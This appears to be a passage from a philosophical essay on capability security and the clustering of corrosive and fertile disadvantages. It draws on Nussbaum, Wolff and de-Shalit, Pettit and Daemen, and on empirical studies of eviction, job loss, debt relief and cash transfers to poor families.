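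Sometimes a government can avoid the argument by reducing what a person must give up to use an opportunity. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, discusses some American welfare rules that put poor single mothers in much the same position, requiring them to accept full-time work even when they have no access to good child care. She calls such a choice tragic, meaning that every option denies somebody something that justice requires, and she thinks a government should look for ways to stop it from arising. In India, poor parents kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages, and the Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. Good child care near the mother's home might likewise make the job a genuine opportunity,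 and it would then matter much less how we weigh what she gives up to take it.

Another drawback of leaving the matter to democratic politics is that one parliament can withdraw what another has granted. If the mother's support may end after the next election, she can feed her children without unreasonable sacrifice today but cannot rely on doing so next year.

### Nussbaum's capability security

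The mother lacks what Nussbaum calls capability security. Nussbaum's own example is Vasanti, a woman from the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers improved her health and her prospects of work, but they could demand repayment at any time or turn her out of the house. A loan from SEWA, the Self-Employed Women's Association, gave her security, because as long as she worked regularly, she could make the payments and even save a little.

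For Nussbaum, capability security is objective, and a government does not provide it by deceiving people into feeling safe. In their reply to her, Wolff and de-Shalit add that being free from worry also matters to people. They do not really disagree with her, since someone with good reason to feel safe will usually worry less. But people can have security without freedom from worry, or the reverse, so a government that wants them to have both must tell them about their protections as well as create them.

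Nussbaum pays more attention than Wolff and de-Shalit to the institutions that make a capability secure. For each capability, she asks how well it is protected from market swings and power politics. Many countries protect capabilities with a written constitution that is hard to amend, so a small majority cannot remove those protections. But a constitution adds to people's security only if they can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

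A constitution could partly protect the single mother from the outcome of the next election by guaranteeing parents a decent minimum and leaving the amount to parliament. This is close to what Nussbaum recommends. She wants all citizens to have a minimum level of every central capability, but she thinks ordinary democratic politics should help decide what that level is.

### A tenant with a kind landlord

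Vasanti's brothers had power over her whether or not they were likely to use it. To see how much this matters, suppose Ruth rents a flat where the law allows landlords to evict tenants whenever they like. Her landlord is kind, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that he will evict her in any given year. Across the border, tenants have full legal protection and can be evicted only if they fall behind with the rent. Their yearly chance of eviction is also 1 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth's home is as secure as theirs.

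Wolff and de-Shalit do not give a clear answer. If we go by her chance of keeping the flat, Ruth is as secure as the protected tenants. But they also treat security as a power to sustain a functioning, and Ruth has little of that power because she could do nothing to stay if her landlord changed his mind. She may also put up with damp for fear of annoying him, protecting her home at the expense of her health. This inverse cross-category risk can make her housing insecure by their definition even if he never thinks of evicting her.

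Nussbaum would probably call Ruth insecure. She considers the loan from Vasanti's brothers insecure because they could withdraw it, without asking how likely that was. But she also describes security as a matter of reasonable expectations, and Ruth can reasonably expect to stay.

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the political philosopher Henry Shue treats a right as grounds for demanding that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. He argues that physical security and subsistence, which includes shelter, are basic rights because nobody can enjoy other rights without them. On this account, a right that exists only on paper is not enough. The guarantee has to cover only standard threats, so society does not owe Ruth protection against meteorites, but eviction is one of the most ordinary threats to a rented home. Ruth has a home but does not enjoy a right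 to it, because her only protection against eviction is one man's kindness.

Reeves (2015) argues in *Standard Threats* that human rights largely protect people against having risk imposed on them, not against harm as such. If so, Ruth may have little complaint against her landlord, who exposes her to hardly any risk. She has a better complaint against the state, which leaves every tenant in the country dependent on a landlord's goodwill, including tenants whose landlords are not kind.

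Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican theory of freedom, holds that people are free only if others could not interfere with them at will. A slave is unfree even if his master is too kind ever to give him an order. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit extends the idea to other goods that depend on what would happen if circumstances changed. If a friend would desert you as soon as you fell ill, the friendship is flawed even while you are well. On this view, Ruth is not free because her landlord could put her out if he took a dislike to her, whether the chance of this is one in a hundred or one in a million. This also explains why she keeps quiet about the damp. She depends on her landlord's goodwill, so she has reason to protect it.

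Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, objects that Pettit's account is about robustness rather than security. Security concerns what may happen from now on, given the world as it is, while robustness concerns what would happen if the world were different in some relevant way. So even if a person needs some goods to be robust to live well, this does not explain the value of security.

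Herington's distinction seems right, and it suggests that Ruth's home may be secure even though her landlord dominates her. Conversely, a protected tenant who can barely pay the rent may well lose her home, even though no landlord can evict her on a whim. In practice, insecurity and domination often go together. Ruth's 1 per cent depends on her landlord's character and would no longer apply if he died and his heir wanted to sell, whereas a law would bind the heir too.

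### Security, knowledge and sureness

In *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, Stephen John (2011) asks why it should be bad for a person now that she may be unable to meet her physical needs later. He rejects the answer that security matters because it frees people from fear, and draws instead on reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from a reliable source. If you look at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, you have a true belief about the time but do not know the time. Someone who keeps finding enough to eat by luck is in a similar position, since her needs are met but she has nothing to rely on. John connects the value of security with what agents need when they can foresee and control little.

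On John's definition, a person has complete physical security if she would be warranted in believing that her needs will be met across the range of plausible futures, and if that belief would be true. This does not require a law, since a landlord's kindness can be reliable, perhaps more so than a statute that no court enforces. Which futures are plausible depends on how far ahead Ruth is looking. If her landlord is healthy and does not intend to sell, she can safely plan to be in the flat next spring. But if she is choosing a school where her children will spend ten years, she has to allow for his death or a change of heart. Her home may therefore be secure enough for short-term plans but not for long-term ones.

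Herington accepts that planning matters but doesn't think it requires a person to actually be safe. To plan rationally, Ruth only has to believe that she will keep her home. To make the general point, he imagines three women who have heart tests on their thirtieth birthdays. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her suddenly in any year. Bao has the same defect but is told she is healthy because of a laboratory mix-up. Carol really is healthy. All three live outwardly identical lives until a car accident kills them at forty. Herington thinks Ava's life was worse because of her fear, but Bao's was as good as Carol's.

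If Herington is right, Ruth loses nothing by lacking protection as long as she feels safe, plans accordingly and never has to leave. But he is judging a life after it has ended. He grants that risk matters when we judge in advance, as a government has to do with both tenants and contaminated wells. Ruth also has a practical reason to want to know whether she is safe, because if her confidence is mistaken, she may commit her children to a school they will soon have to leave.

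In *Being Sure and Living Well*, the political philosopher Josette Daemen (2022) defines full security, which she calls "sureness", by both the facts and the person's attitude to them. A person has it if she is bound to enjoy a good in the future, believes that she will, and is not afraid of losing it. An employee who is about to get a new contract but does not know it, and lies awake worrying, lacks full job security. Daemen also distinguishes security from control, since we can be sure of fine weather at the weekend even though it does not depend on us.

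*Just to be sure?* (Daemen, 2024) describes a renter very like Ruth, whose landlord plans to go on letting the home to him. He knows this and is not afraid of losing his home, so he has all three parts of security. By this standard Ruth is very nearly secure, with or without a law. But Daemen's account still lets us object to her situation, because it relates security to the separate values of well-being, freedom and equality. She distinguishes the securities that belong in an egalitarian society, such as secure access to enough to meet one's needs, from those that do not, such as the security of wealth beyond what is sufficient. This distinction helps with a conflict that the other accounts barely discuss. Protecting Ruth makes her landlord less sure that he can do as he likes with his property, and an egalitarian needs some reason to put her security before his.

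Ruth will probably keep her home, but she depends on her landlord's goodwill to do so. Both facts matter to a government. If it looked only at the probability, it would miss why she does not complain about the damp. But the probability still matters, because a neighbour whose landlord is already looking for new tenants is just as much in a landlord's power and needs help before Ruth does. A law protecting all tenants would help both of them, and officials would not have to find out which landlords are kind.

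### Security with conditions

Daemen also holds that security can be conditional. An income can be secure even if a person has to work for it, provided she is sure to meet this condition. Vasanti likewise had to work regularly to keep up the payments on her SEWA loan.

But some conditions seem to make a capability insecure. Leah can be fairly sure of her family's support as long as she conforms, and Ruth can be fairly sure of her flat as long as she never complains. Both may be certain to meet the condition, since they see no alternative. Their cases differ from Vasanti's because it was reasonable to expect Vasanti to work, but not to expect Leah to give up her education or Ruth to breathe damp air.

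An account of capability security should therefore include the test of whether an opportunity is genuine. A capability is secure only if a person can count on keeping it by doing what can reasonably be expected of her.

### What security is worth

John Stuart Mill called security "the most vital of all interests", because if a stronger person could take anything from us the next instant, only the pleasure of the moment would be worth having. This is a powerful argument for having some security, but it doesn't show that more security is always worth what we give up for it, since most people who lack complete security are not in danger of losing everything at once.

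Suppose that Ruth's neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of eviction each year, and could reduce it to 1 per cent by moving to a flat with legal protection. The new flat is otherwise no better and costs £600 a year more. On the odds alone, the move makes sense only if eviction would be at least as bad for her as losing £15,000 (£600 divided by 0.04, the reduction in risk). It probably would not be if she has savings and could easily find another flat, but it might be if she has children at a local school and a job she can reach only from that area.

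Ruth's chance of eviction is already 1 per cent, so the same move would not make her any more likely to keep a home. By the neighbour's calculation, the £600 would be wasted. Pettit would see it as the price of no longer depending on her landlord's goodwill, and Ruth might gladly pay it to be able to complain about the damp. The amount she would pay is some guide to how much this independence matters to her, but a poor one if she has little money.

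Wolff and de-Shalit don't say how much of a functioning is worth giving up to make it more secure, but their test of cost sets a limit. The neighbour has a genuine opportunity to make her home secure if she can find the £600 by taking a cheaper holiday, but a merely formal one if she can find it only by eating less. Nussbaum would add that below a decent minimum, no exchange of one capability for another is just, even when one option is clearly better. On that view, a government should make secure housing affordable rather than leave the neighbour to choose between security and food.

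Security can also reduce a person's options. A five-year lease that binds both sides protects a tenant from eviction but may stop her from taking a job in another city. If the law binds only landlords, she can leave when she likes, but some owners may decide not to let their flats. According to Daemen (2022), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's broader "tradeoff thesis" is that more freedom in a society generally means less security, and vice versa, so governments should look for the balance that maximises welfare.

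Daemen argues that freedom and security can conflict but can also support each other. Tenancy law, for example, might leave Ruth fewer flats to choose from but make her freer in her own, because she could ask for repairs without risking her home. Whether she gains overall depends on which options matter to her and what she would have to give up or risk to use them, not only on how many flats she can choose from.

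Daemen also argues that security can make a life worse, and she told Leiden University (2024) that it has value only when it contributes to well-being, freedom and equality. If she is right, governments have no reason to make everything in people's lives as secure as possible. They have much better reason to secure the things whose loss would ruin other plans. For example, a tenant who knows she can keep her home can better choose which other risks to take.

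## Corrosive disadvantage and the clustering of disadvantages

A tenant who loses her home may miss work while she looks for somewhere to live, her children may have to change schools, and the strain may make her ill. Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive when it causes others in this way. *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), their reply to Nussbaum, gives drug addiction, homelessness and, more tentatively, uncontrollable debt as examples. Their hesitation about debt seems wise, because people often borrow too much after a setback such as illness or job loss, and the debt may then be as much a symptom of their troubles as a cause.

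### Clustering, common causes and severity

Disadvantages cluster if they tend to fall on the same people. Wolff and de-Shalit describe clustering as "joint frequency", which a researcher can establish by counting, without knowing why the disadvantages occur together. They use clustering to identify the worst off. To decide where to intervene, a government also needs to know which disadvantages cause the others.

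Pratt and Hyder (2016), in *How can health systems research reach the worst-off?*, conflate corrosive disadvantage with the clustering of disadvantages. They take corrosive disadvantage to mean large shortfalls, or insecurity, in a cluster of important functionings. This describes people whose disadvantages have clustered, but it leaves out whether one disadvantage caused the others. A woman could be ill, isolated and badly housed for three unrelated reasons, and a better flat would then do nothing for her health or her friendships. The confusion does little harm in Pratt and Hyder's paper, because they wanted a way to choose populations for health research. It would do more harm in a housing ministry, which needs to know whether better housing would reduce people's other disadvantages.

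Disadvantages can also cluster because they share a cause. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 adults grew up in poor homes. Half of these 200 left school early and half are in bad health, but the early leavers among them are no more likely to be ill than the rest. Among the other 800, a tenth left school early and a tenth are in bad health, again with no connection between the two. In the whole town, 58 of the 180 early leavers are in bad health (32 per cent), compared with 122 of the other 820 (15 per cent). Early leavers are about twice as likely to be ill, but the corrosive disadvantage, if there is one, is growing up poor, since another year at school would not have made any of them healthier.

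A disadvantage can be corrosive without being severe. Many of the social workers Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed thought their worst-off clients were those who lacked "soft skills", such as knowing how to behave in a job interview or explain a problem to an official. Interviewing badly is a minor problem in itself, but someone who always does so may stay unemployed for years. Wolff and de-Shalit also allow that a severe disadvantage might have little effect on the rest of a person's life, though they are not sure this happens in practice. Such a person would have a strong claim to help, but not because the disadvantage was corrosive.

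### From one year to the next, and from parents to children

The effects of a corrosive disadvantage may take years to appear. Wolff and de-Shalit describe someone who loses his job, then his home, then his friends and finally his health. They call this accumulation "dynamic clustering", but note that the sequence alone does not establish that each loss caused the next.

Wolff and de-Shalit also think that corrosive effects can pass from parents to children. Better-educated parents tend to talk to their children more and use a wider vocabulary, which helps the children at school and later in finding work. Children who know fewer words find it frustrating to communicate, and are more likely to lose their temper or even become violent. Wolff and de-Shalit claim that some functionings are at greater risk for the children of disadvantaged parents, who have to put in more effort, or endanger something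 else, to secure them. They do not claim that these children are bound to do worse.

This is plausible, but parents and children share much besides conversation, including genes, income and a neighbourhood. Any of these might explain why the children of badly educated parents struggle at school.

### Rank, health and the law

Wolff and de-Shalit identify the worst off by looking for people who do badly on several of the six most important functionings at once. No survey had measured all six, so in chapter 7 of *Disadvantage* they rely on other people's research and present the result as a pilot.

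Much of the evidence on how disadvantages cluster comes from epidemiology. Michael Marmot argues in *Status Syndrome* (2004) that the lower people rank in a hierarchy, the less control they have over their lives, the worse their health is and the sooner they die. He thinks money makes a large difference to health only at low incomes, where it increases people's capabilities. Every society ranks its members, but health declines more steeply with rank in some societies than in others. Marmot concludes that low rank damages health to the extent that it deprives people of autonomy and full participation in social life.

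In a joint report, Marmot and Richard Wilkinson add that unemployed people and their families have a substantially higher risk of premature death, even after allowing for other factors. They also report that people with poor health, no home and no access to work are nine times as likely to use hard drugs as people with none of these problems.

These strong associations between important functionings support the claim that disadvantages cluster, but they are weaker evidence of what causes what. People can lose their homes because of addiction, but they may also start taking drugs while sleeping on the street. Low rank may damage health, but illness can also keep people from being promoted, and a hard childhood can lead to both low rank and poor health. Marmot's comparison of societies suggests that the link between rank and health is not fixed, but societies differ in many other ways that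 could affect it.

Knowing which disadvantage came first helps to identify which one caused the other. Tania Burchardt followed a group of people over several years and found that those who were poor, unemployed or had low qualifications had a higher risk of becoming disabled later. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest that poor people may take more dangerous jobs, suffer from chronic stress or be unable to pay for treatment when public health care fails them. Most people think of disability as a cause of poverty, since it makes work harder to find, but a later disability cannot have caused the earlier poverty. An undiagnosed illness could still have contributed to both.

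The political theorist Brian Barry describes a cluster of disadvantages whose causes are easier to see, because legislators created many of them. In *Why Social Justice Matters* (2005), he discusses the "three strikes" laws of more than twenty American states, under which people with earlier serious convictions received much longer sentences. In some states, a third conviction meant life in prison. These laws fell disproportionately on black Americans. According to Barry, their share of third-strike prisoners in California was six times their share of the population.

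People convicted of drug offences also faced a lifetime ban on welfare benefits, and few employers would hire them. With neither wages nor benefits, they were likely to return to crime. They lost the vote as well, which weakened their control over their environment and their sense of belonging to a political community.

The law took away these people's benefits and votes because they were convicted, so no statistical study is needed to establish that conviction caused both losses. But whether the loss of benefits drove them back to crime cannot be determined from the sentencing figures.

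People sometimes spread a disadvantage themselves by endangering one functioning to protect another. In Israel, 42 per cent of Jews reported neglecting their teeth to protect other aspects of their health, as did 64 per cent of Israeli Arabs, who tend to be poorer. Wolff and de-Shalit think such trade-offs make clustering almost inevitable among people who cannot afford to look after everything at once. Such economies may also harm children. When more Israeli families became poor in the late 1990s, teachers repeatedly reported that hungry pupils could not concentrate and that their work was getting worse.

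### How strong the clustering is

Wolff and de-Shalit chose most of these examples because they show clustering. In broader surveys, clustering can be fairly weak, even where one would expect it to be strong.

One such survey appears in their own chapter on measurement. Jonathan Bradshaw and Naomi Finch compared three signs of poverty in Britain: a low income, a lack of things that most people consider necessities, and feeling poor. Each applied to between 17 and 20 per cent of people. A third of the population was poor by at least one measure, but only 5.7 per cent by all three. The overlap is small for three measures of the same thing, though if they had been unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent would have been poor by all three. People who were poor by all three measures also had the most other problems. Sixty per cent of them went without services, compared with 46 per cent of everyone who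 lacked necessities and 4 per cent of people who were not poor at all.

Heap, Fors and Lennartsson (2016), in *Coexisting Disadvantages in later Life*, examined whether disadvantages clustered among 765 Swedes aged 76 and over. They recorded physical illness, psychological problems, the need for help with everyday tasks such as dressing, and limited financial or social resources. People had limited financial resources if they could not raise 14,000 kronor (about £1,180) from their own means within a week. They had limited social resources if they neither visited others nor had visitors, or if they lacked somebody to help them, listen to them or keep them company.

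Heap and colleagues then measured how strongly physical illness was associated with each of the other problems, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. The association was 0.34 for needing help with everyday tasks, 0.28 for psychological problems and 0.22 for limited financial resources. Heap and colleagues describe these associations as moderate to low. The association with limited social resources was 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

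We can also use their figures to work out how many people would have had several problems if the five had been unrelated.

| Number of problems | People who had them (%) | Expected if the problems were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| One | 35.5 | 43.7 |
| Two | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| Three or more | 10.4 | 6.4 |

The problems did cluster, since more people had either none or at least three than chance alone would produce. But the effect is modest. 32 per cent of people had two or more problems, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance.

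The study may understate how much disadvantages cluster over a lifetime, because it covers only people who lived to 76, and those with the most problems may have died earlier. The study also suggests that the central disadvantage in a cluster changes with age. Among people of working age, other researchers have usually found that it is a lack of money. In this sample it was more often illness, which affected 86.5 per cent of those with two or more problems.

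Social class made a difference too. Unskilled manual workers were about 17 percentage points more likely than people from the higher non-manual occupations to have two or more problems, but the groups did not differ clearly in the share with exactly one. One possible explanation is that a working life in a poor job leads to both illness and low savings, without either causing the other.

*Undeserving, Disadvantaged, Disregarded* (Salonen, Ohisalo and Laihiala, 2018) reports a survey of 3,474 people at 37 charity food aid distributions in eleven Finnish municipalities in 2012 and 2013. About 77 per cent were pensioners, unemployed or laid off, and roughly 40 per cent had only a basic education. However, a fifth had been through higher education, and nearly one in ten had a job. Salonen and colleagues conclude that people resort to food aid mainly because of deep economic disadvantage, and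 that further disadvantages accumulate more for some recipients than for others.

The survey is better evidence about who queues for food than about how far disadvantages cluster in Finland as a whole. It covered only people in food queues, and the researchers chose the largest venues, whose users may not be typical. Even so, it gives a reason not to treat "the poor" as a single group with the same problems. A pensioner who comes for the bread may have a secure home and good friends that others in the queue lack.

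### Eviction as a test of causation

Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that causes are hard to establish in this field. Robert Haveman and Barbara Wolfe, after surveying many studies, concluded that children do slightly worse at school if their mothers work, whereas Susan Mayer thinks the research shows the opposite. Politicians are often less cautious. Ronald Reagan claimed that poverty had grown in America because government programmes had broken up poor families. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that he may have been right, but that we cannot tell why a policy failed just from the fact that it did.

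The ideal experiment would impose a disadvantage on some people at random and compare them with others, but this would be unethical. American housing courts unintentionally come close to doing it. In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2022) linked court records of eviction cases in New York and Cook County, which includes Chicago, to data on earnings, credit, hospital visits and homeless shelters.

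Tenants' earnings and credit scores fell, and their hospital visits rose, during the two years before they came to court. These changes were larger for the tenants who then lost their cases. In the year before the case, the quarterly earnings of tenants who went on to be evicted fell by $337 on average. A simple comparison after the case could therefore show that evicted tenants were poorer than other tenants even if eviction had no effect on their income.

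To get round this, Collinson and colleagues used the fact that both courts assign cases to judges at random and that some judges order more evictions than others. Tenants assigned to strict judges should on average be like those assigned to lenient ones, except that more of them are evicted. Suppose that strict judges' tenants are 10 percentage points more likely to be evicted and 0.5 percentage points more likely to enter a shelter later. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives 0.05, an estimate that eviction raises a tenant's chance of entering a shelter by 5 percentage points. The method requires that a judge's strictness affect tenants only through the eviction order.

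Collinson and colleagues estimated that an eviction order raised the chance of staying in an emergency shelter by 3.4 percentage points in the first year, to more than four times the rate among other tenants in court. It reduced earnings by $323 a quarter in the first year and by $613, or 14 per cent, in the second. Hospital visits rose by 29 per cent in the year after the case, and visits for mental health more than doubled. Five to six years after the case, the tenants' finances were still worse than they would otherwise have been. Women and black tenants bore most of the effects on housing and earnings.

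This is good evidence that losing a home is corrosive, because the harm spread to income, health and credit. But contrary to what people expect, the tenants did not end up in poorer neighbourhoods, and the fall in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates also apply only to cases in which the choice of judge could change the outcome. Tenants whom every judge would evict might suffer either more or less harm.

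In *The Effects of Eviction on Children*, Collinson, Dutz and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to children in the two cities to test whether the damage passes from one generation to the next. An eviction order caused children to miss about four more days of school in the first full school year after the case. High school pupils earned fewer course credits. Among older children, eviction reduced the high school graduation rate by 12.5 percentage points; the rate was 67.6 per cent among those whose families were not evicted. The effects were worse for boys. Girls were more likely to move in with grandparents or other relatives, who may have given them some stability.

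Younger children's test scores hardly changed, and eviction did not separate children from their mothers or fathers. Some families left the school district, so the graduation result depends partly on which pupils the researchers could still trace. It looks fairly robust, though, because Collinson and colleagues calculate that it would lose statistical significance only if graduation rates differed by more than 30 percentage points between the children who left because of eviction and those who would have stayed anyway. It is also stronger evidence of an effect on the next generation than the research on vocabulary, because the judge's strictness is unrelated to the parents' genes or education.

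Evidence from research without random assignment is less consistent. *Residential Evictions by Life Course, Type, and Timing*, which used data on women from 2021 to 2024, found that those who had ever had a court-ordered eviction were 1.16 times as likely to report poor health. It found no clear association for evictions in the previous two years, although one would expect recent evictions to have the largest effect. There may have been too few recent evictions to detect an effect, since the estimate is compatible with anything from an 18 per cent lower risk to a 28 per cent higher one.

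### Job loss and debt

Studies of job loss face a similar difficulty. Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, so a higher death rate among the unemployed might only reflect their earlier health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, which are less likely to single out sick people. Death rates among the men rose sharply soon after they lost their jobs and were still somewhat higher two decades later. These men had lost good jobs, so the effect may be smaller for casual workers. But the study makes it much less likely that illness explains the whole connection between unemployment and early death.

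The best-known evidence on debt comes from poor households in Singapore that received one-off debt relief from a charity. Qiyan Ong, Walter Theseira and Irene Ng studied these households in *Reducing debt improves psychological functioning and changes decision-making in the poor* (2019). After the relief, the debtors were less anxious and did better on cognitive tests. The number of separate debts cleared mattered as well as the total sum, perhaps because keeping track of many creditors is tiring.

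This design is weaker than the comparison of judges, because it mostly compares people with themselves before the payment. People often seek help when things are at their worst, and some would have recovered without it. Still, the study gives some support to Wolff and de-Shalit's tentative inclusion of debt. Someone who thinks less clearly because of debt may make worse decisions about work or money, which could lead to further losses.

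### Whether every disadvantage is corrosive

Wolff and de-Shalit apply the term widely. In chapter 8 they describe lack of education, poor affiliation, poverty and constant worry about money as corrosive. They even grant that lacking a sense of humour might be corrosive for someone trying to make friends in the first year at university. A critic could object that almost any disadvantage damages something else in some setting. If so, calling a disadvantage corrosive gives a government no reason to deal with it first.

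The concept is more useful if we treat corrosiveness as a matter of degree and count only serious damage to the functionings that people consider most important. A humourless student, for example, may have fewer friends, but he is unlikely to lose his health or his place on the course. We can then measure how many further serious losses a disadvantage causes for every hundred people who suffer it. Comparing it with other disadvantages that are about as bad in themselves keeps corrosiveness separate from severity.

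Counting how many more people are harmed, rather than the percentage change, can change which effects look most alarming. Eviction more than quadruples the use of emergency shelters, but use is so low to begin with that only three or four more tenants in every hundred go to one during the first year. Eviction reduces high school graduation by less than a fifth, but about twelve more in every hundred older children do not graduate. We cannot yet rank eviction, job loss and debt this way, because researchers have measured different outcomes for each.

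Any such ranking would also apply only to a particular society. In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3 per cent among people with four years of education or less, and 4.5 per cent among those with at least sixteen. Wolff and de-Shalit conclude that lacking education is always very corrosive, especially for finding work. But they point out that education is partly a "positional" good, meaning that some of its value depends on how many other people have it. Leaving school at sixteen is a greater obstacle to finding work where most applicants have degrees than where few do.

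How corrosive a disadvantage is depends partly on the setting. A drug conviction was so corrosive in the United States partly because legislators had made it a ground for losing benefits and the right to vote. The concept is still useful, because a government may be able to change the setting even when it cannot prevent the original disadvantage. For example, a city that rehoused evicted families close to their children's schools might help more of the children graduate, even if it could not stop the evictions.

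## Fertile functionings, and whether the capability or its use is fertile

A city that rehouses evicted families is trying to undo a corrosive disadvantage. Wolff and de-Shalit also want governments to look for fertile functionings, whose benefits spread to other functionings. They treat this as a separate search because what helps people recover is often not the opposite of what harmed them.

### How benefits spread

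In chapter 7 of *Disadvantage*, a fertile functioning is one that spreads its good effects over several categories, either directly or by reducing the risk to other functionings. Suppose an immigrant learns to read the local language. She can now follow the instructions on her medicine, which improves her health directly. She can also understand a letter warning that her housing benefit will stop unless she replies within a fortnight. Even if no such letter comes, her home is more secure because she could deal with one. On the functioning map, her bar for health becomes taller and her bar for shelter wider. A survey that recorded only how well people were doing at the time would miss the second benefit.

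Wolff and de-Shalit call a truly fertile functioning a "golden lever" of social policy. One attraction is that it may let a government treat problems it cannot treat directly. They doubt, for example, that medicine alone can cure melancholy or chronic stress for long.

How fertile a functioning is depends on the setting. Soft skills, such as knowing how to deal with officials, help more where officials have some discretion than where the rules are rigid. Some of these skills also benefit one person at another's expense. A patient who knows which surgeon is best may get a better operation, but somebody else gets a less skilled one. But nobody loses if a teenager learns to manage a bank account or a father learns to be a better parent. A government should therefore check whether a functioning would still bring benefits if everyone had it.

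Wolff and de-Shalit admit that researchers know much less about fertile functionings than about corrosive disadvantages. Their example is Richard Wilkinson's *The Impact of Inequality*, which gives a lot of evidence that low status, having few friends and a painful early childhood damage health. The only remedy Wilkinson discusses at any length is for employees to own a majority stake in the businesses they work in. Wolff and de-Shalit like the idea but find the evidence that it would improve health very sketchy.

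### The way in and the way out

Wolff and de-Shalit argue that having something is not necessarily fertile just because lacking it is corrosive. Someone who lives in constant fear of assault will suffer in many parts of her life, but full bodily integrity does not always lead to further advantages. A sense of humour may be the opposite case, because it helps people through life but those without one may lose little.

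They add that removing the cause of a problem may not solve it. If a child becomes addicted to drugs because his parents abuse him, ending the abuse may not end the addiction, even if his parents become loving. He may need medical and psychological treatment as well. If a steamroller runs someone over, reversing it will not cure him. The cause also can't always be inferred from the cure, since aspirin gets rid of headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin.

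These cases illustrate two different asymmetries. Suppose we score a woman's health from 0 to 100. She scores 40 while she fears assault, 70 when she is as safe as most people, and still 70 with a bodyguard. Losing ordinary safety lowers her score by 30 points and the bodyguard adds nothing, so a lack of safety looks corrosive but safety doesn't look fertile. But if she starts in danger and reaches ordinary safety, she may gain the whole 30 points, which would make safety very fertile for her. Bodily integrity seems not to be fertile only because we are thinking of someone who already has enough of it.

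The addict's case is different. If fear has permanently damaged the woman's health, it may recover only to 50 when she is safe again. She then regains less health than she lost, even though she is as safe as before.

This second asymmetry matters more for Wolff and de-Shalit's purposes, because they want to help the worst off. A government that gives priority to people in danger needs to know whether they recover when the danger ends, but not whether bodyguards would benefit everyone else.

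### More money for poor families

Wolff and de-Shalit's main example from social science is Susan Mayer's work on poor American children. They weigh less at birth than rich children, do worse on school tests, drop out more often and earn less as adults. Mayer agrees that money for basic needs makes a large difference. But she argues that once a family can meet those needs, the parents' characteristics matter more to how children turn out than anything else money can buy.

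She calculated what would happen if the average income of the poorest fifth of families doubled from $10,000 to $20,000 in 1992 dollars. The overall high school dropout rate would fall only from 17.3 to 16.1 per cent, and average schooling would rise from 12.80 to 12.83 years. Male idleness would increase, and the share of young women who became single mothers would hardly change.

The effect on dropping out is larger than it looks, because the rate covers all children but only a fifth of families receive the money. If those families have about a fifth of the children, the dropout rate among them falls by roughly 6 percentage points (1.2 divided by 0.2), about half the effect of eviction on graduation in New York and Chicago. The benefit is not negligible, though this would be an expensive way to keep children in school. The calculation also includes money that many families would have needed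 for basic goods, since the official poverty line for a family of four was then about $14,000, so it does not isolate the effect of money beyond the minimum.

Mayer infers that poor children's bad outcomes are not enough to prove that low income itself harms them. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that low income may well cause the harm even if raising income would not undo it. On their view, being unable to earn a proper income is corrosive because it often deprives people of genuine opportunities, but earning more is not necessarily fertile once people have enough. They also remark that income is not a functioning, only a precondition of many functionings, but this matters little because their own definition allows that preconditions may be fertile too.

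Baby's First Years, a randomised trial in the United States, tests directly whether more money helps poor children. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St Paul shortly after they gave birth. A lottery assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20 a month. Both groups could spend the money as they liked. The larger payment increased a typical family's income by nearly a fifth. The payments were meant to last a little over three years, but the researchers later extended them to more than six.

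The first results, from when the children were about a year old, were encouraging. In *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity*, Troller-Renfree and colleagues (2022) reported more high-frequency brain activity among children whose mothers received the larger payment. Other researchers have linked such activity to later language and thinking skills. But the pandemic had interrupted the home visits, leaving usable recordings for only 435 infants, and the evidence weakened once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

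In *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development at Four Years of Age*, Noble and colleagues (2025) found that the transfer had no significant effect on four-year-olds' language, executive function (skills such as concentrating and resisting impulses), social and emotional problems, or brain activity.

Wolff and de-Shalit report Mayer's view that poor families would spend extra money mostly on more expensive consumer goods. One of their interviewees offered the explanation that people whose lives have improved expect further improvement and save for it, while the very poor fear losing what they have and may reasonably spend it on a child's wedding. This does not seem to explain the trial's results, because the mothers who received more cash spent more money on things for their children and more time on activities such as reading to them.

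The trial gives Mayer some support, since even families below the poverty line gained less than many people had hoped. But the payments may have been too small, and government aid during the pandemic helped both groups. Some benefits may also appear only later, and we cannot tell from test scores at age four whether a child will finish school.

The results are less helpful to Wolff and de-Shalit, whose view requires both that low income does harm and that extra income does little good. If $313 more a month makes no difference to a poor child's language, then $313 less would probably make little difference to a child in a slightly richer family. Lasting damage from earlier poverty is also unlikely to explain the lack of effect, because the payments began soon after birth. So for these outcomes, the trial gives at least as much reason to doubt that modest differences in income cause the harm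 as to think that money comes too late to repair it.

### Homes for people who have none

Lasting damage is much more likely among people who have been homeless for years. At Home/Chez Soi, a trial that ran in Vancouver, Winnipeg, Toronto, Montreal and Moncton between 2009 and 2013, enrolled more than 2,000 people with a mental illness who had typically spent nearly five years of their lives homeless. Participants were randomly assigned either to the services already available in their city or to "Housing First", which gave them help finding an ordinary flat and a subsidy towards the rent. They did not have to give up drink or drugs or accept psychiatric treatment first. A support team visited them and gave more intensive support to those with greater needs.

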